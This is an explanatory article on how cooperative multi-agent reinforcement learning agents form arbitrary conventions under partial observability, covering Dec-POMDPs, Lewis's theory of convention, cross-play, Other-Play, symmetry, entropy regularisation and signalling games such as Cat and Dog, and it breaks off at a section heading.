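# Arbitrary conventions and broken handshakes in multi-agent learning under partial observability

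## Learning to cooperate without seeing everything

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. In its cooperative form, all the agents receive the same reward. Often they also have partial observability, meaning that each agent receives only some of the information about the environment's current state. Agents that train together in these conditions tend to develop their own ways of coordinating, which work well within the group but can fail with new partners.

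Suppose two cooks work in a simulated restaurant where each order is for either onion soup or tomato soup. Only the first cook can see the order, only the second can reach the pot, and they can't talk. After many practice rounds they settle on a code in which the first cook puts an onion on the middle counter for tomato soup and leaves the counter bare for onion soup. The code works every time until a new cook replaces the second, having practised in a kitchen where the code was reversed. Both cooks know their jobs, but now every order comes out wrong. The details of this example are invented, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built kitchens of this kind for learning agents in *OvercookedV2*, and describe agents that signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, such agents stall or repeatedly deliver the wrong dish.

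### One world, several partial views

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, reach it by taking the standard model of one agent with incomplete information and extending it to several agents, each with observations of its own. A Dec-POMDP has these parts:

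- a set of agents;
- a set of states, where a state is a complete description of the world at one moment (in the kitchen: where the cooks stand, what is in the pot, what the display shows);
- a set of actions for each agent, one choice from each making up a joint action;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, with a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations;
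- a reward function R, which pays the whole team one number for each state and joint action;
- a probability distribution over starting states, and either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step every agent receives its observation and picks an action, the team collects its reward, and the world moves on. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The record it works from is its history, the sequence of its own observations o and actions a up to now:

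hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action after each history. Because no agent observes the state directly, remembering usually pays, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains: a cook who saw the signal two steps ago and has since turned to the pot still needs it. All the agents' policies together form the joint policy, and its value is the total reward that the team can expect from following it:

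J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the joint action at step t.

An agent can use its history to form a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. A single agent in a fixed environment can compute this belief from its history and the environment's rules. With a teammate, the agent also needs to know the teammate's policy, because that determines what the teammate's actions reveal. Suppose the two soups are equally likely and the second cook sees an onion on the counter. If the first cook puts an onion out for nine in ten tomato orders and one in ten onion orders, the chance that the order is tomato is 0.9. If the first cook uses the opposite code, the same observation makes the chance 0.1, and if the first cook puts out onions at random, the chance stays at 0.5.

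*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the everyday example of a driver who comes up behind stopped cars. The driver cannot see the pedestrian in front of them, but can infer that one is there because the other drivers have stopped. How reliable this inference is depends on how accurately the driver models the other drivers.

An agent that knew the full state would still have to predict its partner's action, because the reward depends on the joint action. For example, a cook who knows the order still has to guess whether the other cook is about to fetch the plate. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) therefore uses the term "multi-agent belief" for a belief about both the hidden state and the other agents' policies.

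Exact reasoning of this kind takes a great deal of computation. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents, deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem, and any exact algorithm will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for the single-agent version. Practical methods therefore avoid computing beliefs and commonly train a recurrent neural network instead. The network carries a summary of the history from one step to the next, and the reward shapes what goes into that summary.

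### Familiar partners and strangers

Designers usually train a team by self-play, in which the agents learn with one another and are then tested with the same partners. Often a single learning program controls every player. Self-play searches for the joint policy with the highest J, which does not measure how well the agents would play with partners outside the team.

Cross-play supplies the missing test by putting together agents that trained separately. For a game with two roles, such as the cook who sees the order and the cook at the pot, let A and B be joint policies from two separate training runs, and let A₁ and A₂ be the policies that run A produced for the first and the second role. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of the two runs as

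XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The average covers both ways of mixing the teams, since A's first cook and B's second may score higher together than B's first and A's second. With more than two runs, the scores form a square matrix. The one below uses invented numbers for three runs of the kitchen game.

| | Second cook from A | Second cook from B | Second cook from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cook from A | 100 | 92 | 16 |
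| First cook from B | 96 | 98 | 8 |
| First cook from C | 12 | 16 | 102 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 100. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 40. The self-play–cross-play gap is the first average minus the second, here 60 points.

The single figure hides the pattern, though, because no pair in the table scores near 40. Runs A and B score 94 in cross-play, almost as high as each scores with itself, while C fails with both. A and B have therefore probably found the same code, and C a different one. Wolski and colleagues warn that cross-play scores tend to cluster in this way, so a handful of runs may miss some of the clusters.

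The gap also needs to be read alongside the scores themselves, because two teams that cook nothing, either with their own partners or with each other's, have a gap of zero. A large gap shows that agents do worse with strangers, but not why. Their conventions may clash, or the stranger may lead them into situations they never met in training.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of training agents separately so that they cooperate well when they first meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents the task as a problem for designers. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will have to deal with one another in traffic situations nobody foresaw. The firms cannot agree beforehand on what the cars will do in each situation, so they need to choose a learning method for all of them to use. In the formal version, each designer trains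 a whole team with the agreed method, keeps one member and discards the rest. The agents that were kept then play together for a single episode.

Hu and colleagues let the designers agree on the learning algorithm but not on labels for states, actions and observations, so they cannot agree to "always take the lever on the left". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that this version still rewards an algorithm with a built-in arbitrary rule for breaking ties, even though the task was meant to exclude that sort of prior arrangement. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events of a training run).

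A strict test of that proposition would need several groups to write the same method from scratch, but researchers mostly run one program with different seeds instead. Hu and colleagues defend cross-play between such runs as a proxy that takes less work, arguing that agents which cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with those trained by another method, let alone with people. Failure in cross-play is therefore evidence against a method, but success among near-identical programs does not guarantee success with humans.

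Zero-shot coordination resembles an older problem, ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins a team of any origin and learns about its teammates as it plays. In zero-shot coordination, the partners, like the agent, have prepared to play with strangers, and the policy stays fixed once play begins. A fixed policy can still respond to a partner, because its choices depend on the history, which includes whatever the partner's behaviour has revealed.

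### Lewis on convention

In a 1969 book, the philosopher David Lewis gave the account of convention that still dominates philosophy. It starts from the coordination problem, a situation that people can resolve to their mutual benefit in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together, and either of two restaurants will do as long as both choose the same one.

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity in a population's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each person must also prefer general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. There must be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, for which the same would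 hold. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The two cooks fit one of Lewis's models, the signalling game. *Convention for One* (2026) describes its simplest form. A sender observes which of two states holds and chooses one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of two acts. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either state, as long as sender and receiver agree. Silence can serve as one of the two signals, as the bare counter does.

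Much of this also applies to trained policies. Lewis's conventions persist because nobody gains by deviating alone, which makes them Nash equilibria. Self-play, if it converges, also reaches a Nash equilibrium. One cook could not get more reward by learning further alone, so the code doesn't change. Lewis also requires that each party want the others to conform. A shared reward meets this requirement because a deviation that lowers one agent's reward lowers the whole team's.

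*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game. It calls two conventions incompatible if combining one player's policy from the first with the other players' policies from the second does not produce an equilibrium. The paper's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that learn in simulation to avoid one another and then arrive in a country that drives on the other side of the road. A convention is arbitrary in this sense when another, incompatible one would have worked equally well. Swapping left and right is also a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged.

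Common knowledge does not carry over to learned policies. A policy maps histories to action probabilities, and it can implement a code perfectly without representing what the partner expects, or what the partner expects it to expect. Reasons for conforming do not carry over either. In Lewis's later definition, as Pinto presents it, the belief that others conform gives each person a good reason to do the same. A trained cook puts out the onion because doing so brought reward in training, and its policy may keep producing the signal when the partner across the counter has no use for it. Bard and colleagues treat a learned policy's "conventions" as a convenient abstraction, since the learning agents they study do not encode conventions explicitly.

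Some of Lewis's critics would drop the same conditions even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge requirement. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that their language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with about as much effort. The same test can be applied to machines, since a second training run with another seed shows what else the agents might have learned. Cailin O'Connor, whose work the encyclopedia also discusses, measures how arbitrary a convention is by how likely it was to emerge. By that measure, a code that turns up in nearly every run is less arbitrary than one that turns up in half of them.

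Lewis defines conventions for populations, which makes his definition hard to apply to self-play, where a single program may play every part. *Convention for One* argues that individuals can have conventions with themselves, such as tipping over a medicine bottle at night to show one's later self that the pill has been taken. The standard objection, which the paper takes from Andrei Marmor, is that coordination problems arise from ignorance of what others do, and nobody is ignorant of their own past actions in that way. This objection loses its force under partial observability, because two copies of one program that receive different observations do not know each other's histories, so they need a code as much as two strangers would.

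### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most research on zero-shot coordination has used one of two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three players, and four cards in a game of four or five.

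On each turn a player does one of three things:

- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token, and is possible only when the team has fewer than eight.
- *Play a card.* If it is the next in its colour it joins the stack, and a completed stack also returns a token. If not, the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

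A player who plays or discards a card draws a replacement. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. Each card in a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

A team that loses all its lives scores zero under the published rules, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) scores games this way. Hu and colleagues let such a team keep its points, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

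A hint is a grounded signal because its literal content follows from the rules and needs no prior agreement. But Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Good teams therefore also infer information from which hint a teammate chose and when.

Overcooked is a video game about cooking in a crowded kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified it into a grid-based research environment. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, move it to a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. Each player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. An episode in their experiments lasts 400 timesteps.

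The five original layouts pose different difficulties. In Cramped Room, the players mostly have to avoid collisions, and in Coordination Ring they have to travel round a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player can do part of the work faster than the other. Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can complete a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit they do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them round it.

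The original Overcooked is fully observable, unlike Hanabi and the later kitchens with restricted views. Both players see the whole kitchen and neither has a secret order to signal, so the only thing hidden from a player is how its partner will act.

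## Why equally good solutions can be incompatible

Agents can clash even when they see everything and each has learned to play perfectly with its own partner. This can happen even in a one-round game. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a game in which two players simultaneously choose among three actions and share the payoff. The actions are unnamed, but they fit an example from Treutlein and colleagues, in which two robots about to collide can each swerve left, swerve right or slow down.

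| | Left | Right | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Right | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that always swerves left scores 2 in self-play, the highest possible score, and so does a team that always swerves right. But when a robot from a left-swerving team meets one from a right-swerving team, they score −2. If training ends in either solution equally often, half of the meetings between separately trained robots score 2 and half score −2, for an average of 0. A robot that slows down scores 1 whatever the other robot does, so a population of these robots would average 1. Self-play training doesn't produce this policy because it scores only 1 with its own partner.

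### Symmetry, formally

Left and right are interchangeable here, and the definition of a symmetry makes that precise. A symmetry φ consists of one-to-one relabellings of the states, of each agent's actions and of each agent's observations. It has to leave every part of the Dec-POMDP as it was. With P for the transition function, O for the observation function and b₀ for the distribution over starting states, this means that for all states, joint actions and observations

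P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

b₀(φ(s)) = b₀(s)

Swapping left and right for both robots meets these conditions. It changes (left, left) to (right, right), which also has a payoff of 2, and (left, right) to (right, left), which also has a payoff of −2. Swapping them for only one robot is not a symmetry, because it changes a payoff of 2 to −2.

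A symmetry also turns one policy into another, by the rule φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(h)) = π(a | h). For example, it turns "always left" into "always right". If the whole team switches, the new joint policy earns as much as the old one, J(φ(π)) = J(π). This equality is not guaranteed for a team with one member from π and one from φ(π), which is the team that cross-play creates.

A policy is symmetry-equivariant if every symmetry leaves it unchanged, and otherwise it breaks a symmetry. "Always slow" is equivariant. Tossing a fair coin between left and right is also equivariant but scores 0, so equivariance alone does not make a policy good.

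### How a training run picks a side

Suppose that one neural network controls both robots, and that at some point in training it chooses left with probability p, right with probability q and slow with probability r. Against such a partner, the actions are worth on average

left: 2p − 2q + r

right: −2p + 2q + r

slow: p + q + r = 1

Left is therefore worth 4(p − q) more than right. Whichever of the two the partner favours pays better, however slight the preference.

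Training starts from random network weights, so p and q are almost never exactly equal. Suppose they start at 0.35 and 0.33, with r at 0.32. Left is then worth 0.36, right 0.28 and slow 1. Learning raises the probability of actions that do better than average, so at first both robots shift towards slowing down. As they do, q falls faster than p, so the ratio of p to q grows. Once p is more than three times q, left is worth more than slow. For example, with p at 0.20, q at 0.05 and r at 0.75, left is worth 1.05 and slow 1. From there, each rise in p increases the value of left for both robots, and the run moves towards "always left".

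The robots have no incentive to stay at "always slow" in the meantime, because all three actions earn a reward of 1 against a partner that always slows down. A run with another seed may start with q slightly ahead, and then the same steps lead to "always right". Both outcomes earn the same reward because of the symmetry.

### Boutilier's learners

Chance also determines which solution agents reach when they explicitly reason about each other. In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; written in 1996), two agents repeatedly choose to go left or right. They earn 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. Each agent counts how often the other has gone left and right, starting both counts at one, and makes the best move given those frequencies. If the counts are equal, it picks at random.

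When moves always succeed, each agent can tell what the other did. If their first random choices match, both tallies shift toward the same side and the agents stay coordinated. If A goes left and B goes right, A then expects B to go right and B expects A to go left, so both switch and miss each other again. Their tallies are now even, so they choose at random again. This happens every second round until they match, and the probability that they are still uncoordinated by round k is 1/2^⌊k/2⌋.

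Boutilier then makes each move fail one time in ten, sending the agent to the other side. The agents see where both ended up, but not where the other was trying to go. After a mismatch, A therefore adds 0.9 to right and 0.1 to left, instead of a whole observation of "right", giving 1.1 for left and 1.9 for right. B's tally is the mirror image. Both switch sides, and if the moves succeed again, A's tally becomes 1.938 for left and 2.061 for right. The two numbers are close but never equal, so the agents never choose at random again. As long as every move succeeds, they keep missing each other indefinitely.

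Only a failed move can break the cycle. In simulations with failure rates from 1% to 20%, agents with more reliable moves took longer to coordinate, which Boutilier calls paradoxical. Letting agents choose at random between nearly equally good moves helped somewhat.

Boutilier also wanted agents to be able to stop deliberating once they had a convention. The proposed rule uses only what both agents can see. If both end up on the left, left becomes the convention, even if both had tried to go right and failed. An agent that also used private knowledge, such as which way it had tried to go, might settle on a different convention from its partner and never reconsider. These agents have many rounds to reach a shared convention, whereas in zero-shot coordination two policies play together for only one episode, and each has already chosen its side.

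### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed to remove that choice during training. Their method, Other-Play, replaces the self-play score with the score that a team can expect when each member's policy undergoes a random relabelling:

J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

The symmetries φ₁ and φ₂ are independent draws, with every symmetry equally likely. The robots' problem has two symmetries, one that swaps left and right and one that changes nothing. Under "always left", the robots swerve the same way in half of the draws and different ways in the other half, so J_OP is 0. "Always slow" scores 1 under every draw, so it has the higher J_OP.

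To train on this objective, the program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the task in every episode. The learning algorithm can stay the same. In one of the paper's tests, two players choose among ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Self-play agents settled on one of the nine and usually failed to match agents from other runs, since two independent choices among nine identical levers match only one time in nine. Other-Play agents all chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that can be distinguished without a label.

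In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading learning method for the game. They also tried an auxiliary task that trains the network to predict whether a card is playable or can be discarded. For each version, they trained 12 two-player agents, using four network designs with three seeds each.

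| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play gained nearly 13 points in cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. The auxiliary task alone gained even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry, so broken symmetries were probably not the only problem. The agents' play also suggests this. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner read that hint as "play your second card". Other-Play eliminated codes that depend on a particular colour. But an agent could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because that code treats all colours alike.

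Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so its good cross-play score did not carry over to people.

All these figures date from 2020, and later methods have scored higher. Other-Play seems fairly insensitive to how it is implemented. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, Wolski and colleagues measured cross-play scores of 4.89 between agents from the same implementation and 4.85 between agents from different ones.

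### Ties that Other-Play leaves open

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best method that designers who share no labels could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by defining the label-free coordination game. It keeps the same set-up but gives each designer a randomly relabelled copy of the task, then translates the trained policies back into the original labels before play. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single learning algorithm that does best when all designers use it.

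Other-Play does not always solve this problem, as a game with two levers and two rounds shows. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Without labels on the levers, they can only choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan earns 0.5 on average, the most possible under Other-Play. But a player who repeats and a player who switches always pull different levers after a match, and together they average −0.5. No relabelling of the levers turns repeating into switching, so Other-Play gives no way to choose between the two plans. In the experiments, training with Other-Play produced both equally often.

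Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such ties may explain much of the 8-point gap between self-play and cross-play that remained when SAD used Other-Play in Hanabi. To break the ties, they train up to 32 policies, score each with a fixed random function, and keep the one with the highest score. This gave nearly optimal cross-play scores, and they proved that a version of the method solves the label-free problem. Because the random function is itself an arbitrary rule built into the method, they proposed stricter terms for zero-shot coordination.

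Other-Play can use a difference between players that ought not to matter. In one two-player game, one player has an extra task in the last round that has no bearing on the earlier rounds. Other-Play still uses this difference to determine which player should change levers after a mismatch.

Language models complicate the assumption that agents share no labels, because they learn about a task from a written description. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for a lever game in which one lever has a slightly higher payoff (1.01) and another is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest payoff across this and the related games. In a signalling game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 adopted opposite codes, and each described its own code as the natural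 one in its reasoning.

Labels did help in another game, where programs written by different models converged on matching letters to numbers in alphabetical order. That solution depends on a shared language, though, because translation can change the alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues added the same short text to every model's prompt, telling it to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. When the models chose their moves directly, this lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. It also made the models too cautious in games where they needed to form a convention as they played.

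### Building symmetry in, or learning it

Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries. The list is easy to write for Hanabi's colours, but finding the symmetries of an arbitrary Dec-POMDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid needing this list by training agents in levels, where each agent learns the best response to the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried the same idea without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive cross-play scores.

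Even with a complete list, Other-Play only encourages equivariance. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, guarantee equivariance through the network's design. Their network relabels its input in several ways, computes a response to each version, translates the responses back and averages them. Designers can apply this to an already trained agent. With ten of Hanabi's 120 relabellings, it raised the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' agents trained with SAD and Other-Play from 15.32 to 16.48. It also raised the score of agents trained by independent Q-learning, a basic self-play method, from 10.53 to 13.62.

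The modest gains fit what averaging can do. If a robot always swerves left, averaging makes it swerve left or right with equal probability. Its policy is now symmetric, but it has not learned to slow down.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with relabellings that agents learn. A relabelling counts as an expected return symmetry if it turns the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it changes the rules of the task. The definition covers only policies that keep some chance of trying every action. Two ways of coordinating that reach the same total reward by different routes can therefore count as equivalent. Each designer trains a pool of self-play agents, searches for relabellings that preserve their scores, and uses those relabellings in Other-Play.

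In Hanabi, 11 learned relabellings gave a cross-play score of 21.64, compared with 8.61 for all 120 true symmetries and 4.02 for plain self-play. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, the method raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations cannot map repeating onto switching.

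### High entropy

Forkel and colleagues showed that ordinary self-play can avoid breaking symmetries even when it is not given the symmetries. Many learning algorithms already reward an agent for varying its actions, to encourage exploration. Entropy, −Σ π(a | h) log π(a | h), measures this variety and is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient, α, sets the weight of this bonus.

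The theorem holds for every Dec-POMDP when policies are stored as a table with an adjustable number for each action after each history. When α is above a finite threshold, training has only one resting point, a policy that it no longer changes, and reaches it from any starting point. This policy is symmetry-equivariant, because if a symmetry turned it into a different policy, that policy would be a second resting point.

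The proof covers idealised training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended it to the noisy, finite steps of real training, but that part contained a mistake, and the paper now presents the extension as a conjecture.

In the robot game, p and q at a resting point must satisfy

ln(p/q) = 4(p − q)/α

Equal probabilities for all three actions always satisfy the equations, but unequal ones can do so only if α, the weight on the bonus for variety, is small enough for the advantage of agreeing with the partner to outweigh that bonus. Forkel and colleagues trained robots with α between 0.4 and 1.4 and found the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. Solving the equations for all three actions gives a threshold of about 1.10.

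Just above the threshold, the robots are still rather erratic. At α = 1.2, the resting policy slows down only 44% of the time and swerves to each side 28% of the time, for an average score of 0.69. The last step is therefore to make the trained policy greedy, so that it always takes its most probable action, which is to slow down. This raises the score to 1.

The bonus has to apply to each choice separately. Some algorithms also reward an agent for reaching situations where its later choices can vary, which can make its current choice less varied. If the robots got an extra round with ten pointless actions to choose from whenever they swerved the same way, a larger bonus would make them more likely to settle on one side.

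For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent adjusts its own policy. They changed little apart from α and made the policies greedy after training. The table gives results for one network design with memory, from four runs per setting, or five runs for the five-player game. The higher α is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
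|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, plain self-play with more entropy beat every earlier specialised method, the best of which had reached 24.30. Much of the gap those methods were designed to close therefore came from a routine training setting. The results also make older comparisons harder to interpret, because their self-play baselines may have had too little entropy. Like most cross-play results, these come from runs of a single program.

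Networks that remember only their latest observation needed a much higher α before separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such networks must rely on very specialised conventions to convey information.

On some Overcooked layouts, greedy agents kept improving in cross-play as α increased to 0.50, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. The method failed in Yokai, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

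This can happen in a small game where two players again choose among three actions. They get 3 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and nothing if they differ. The best equivariant policy is to choose C, for a score of 2. But above the threshold, each player faces a partner that acts almost at random. Against such a partner, A and B are worth about 1 each and C only about 0.67, so training ranks C last. The greedy policy then picks A or B at random and scores 1.5. Slowing down ranked first in the robot game because it earns reward even when the partner is unpredictable, while C earns reward only if the partner chooses it too.

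## How hidden information turns actions into codes

The robots in the swerving game had the same information, so they had nothing to tell each other. Under partial observability, one agent often knows something another needs, and any action the other can see may carry that information. In the kitchen example, self-play rewards the onion signal as soon as the second cook responds to it, and the reward is the same whichever soup the onion stands for.

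### Counting the codes

Suppose one agent, the sender, sees which of k equally likely facts holds and can give one of k free signals. The receiver sees only the signal and has to identify the fact. This is Lewis's signalling game with k states instead of two. A perfect code gives each fact its own signal. The first fact can have any of the k signals, the next any of the remaining k − 1, and so on, so there are k! perfect codes. Any rearrangement of the signals turns one perfect code into another, so the signals' meaning is purely conventional, as Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*.

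Suppose a sender from one training run is paired with a receiver from another, and each run is equally likely to find any of the codes. The receiver gets a particular fact right only if both codes use the same signal for it, which has a probability of 1/k. Over all k facts, the receiver therefore gets an average of k × 1/k = 1 right, however large k is. It would do just as well if it ignored the signals and guessed at random.

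| Facts | Possible codes | Average share of facts right | Pairings that are always right | Pairings that are always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 20% | 0.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10% | 0.00003% | 37% |

With two facts, half of the pairings work perfectly and the other half fail every time. As the number of facts grows, perfect matches soon become very rare, while the share of pairings that fail every time settles at about 37%. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) attributes the problem to training, which stores one particular protocol in the policy's parameters rather than the skill of working out a protocol with a new partner.

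The count assumes that signals take no energy. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which a robot moves to a spot on a grid and a camera has to infer the robot's goal from that spot. Each step uses energy, and some goals come up more often than others. Suppose three goals have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three spots are one, two and three steps away. Using the nearest spot for the most common goal and the farthest for the rarest takes 1.5 steps on average, while the reverse takes 2.5. The other four codes fall in between, so strangers who look for the code that uses the least energy should all find the same one.

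If two spots are equally far away, self-play again picks one arbitrarily. Bullard and colleagues therefore compare several trained policies, find the relabellings that turn one into another, and give those relabellings to Other-Play. Learning can also get stuck on an inferior code. Skyrms describes a game where the sender is always penalised for using the wrong signals, yet neither side can gain by switching alone.

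### The Cat and Dog game

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed a small game, later adapted to a kitchen, in which players can use a code without losing any reward or give up some reward to do without one. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob is on the other side of a barrier and can't. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the reward. She can also remove the barrier, which lowers the reward by 5, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5. The table shows the team's total reward.

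| Alice's action | What Bob sees | Bob guesses right | Bob guesses wrong | Bob bails out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the light on | Light on | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Leave the light off | Light off | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Remove the barrier | The pet | 5 | −15 | −4.5 |
| Bail out (total 1) | – | – | – | – |

Alice has two possible facts to signal and two free signals, so there are two perfect codes. The players score 10 if they use the same code and −10 if they use different ones. Let q be the probability that Bob's code matches Alice's. If Bob always guesses, using the light has an expected value of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is more than the 5 from removing the barrier only if q is above 0.75. Partners who trained together have a q of 1. For strangers, q is 0.5 and the light is worth 0, so Alice should remove the barrier.

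Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play teams and paired every Alice with every Bob. All the teams had learned to use the light, and about half of the pairings scored 10 while the rest scored −10.

They also tried a cognitive hierarchy, the level-by-level training described earlier, starting from a player who acts at random. The level-1 Alice bailed out because a random Bob would ignore the pet even if he saw it. Higher levels used the light and split between the two codes, and no level removed the barrier.

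Language models can fail in the same way. In Hayler and colleagues' signalling game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 used opposite codes, with the light meaning a cat for Gemini and a dog for GPT-5.2. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the barrier. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when the prompt said that its partner was a copy of the same model. With that prompt, it mostly turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. The shared written principle against arbitrary conventions solved the problem here. It raised average scores when the models were paired with themselves, from −0.75 to 5 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 4.50 to 5 for GPT-5.2.

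### Arbitrary and grounded signals

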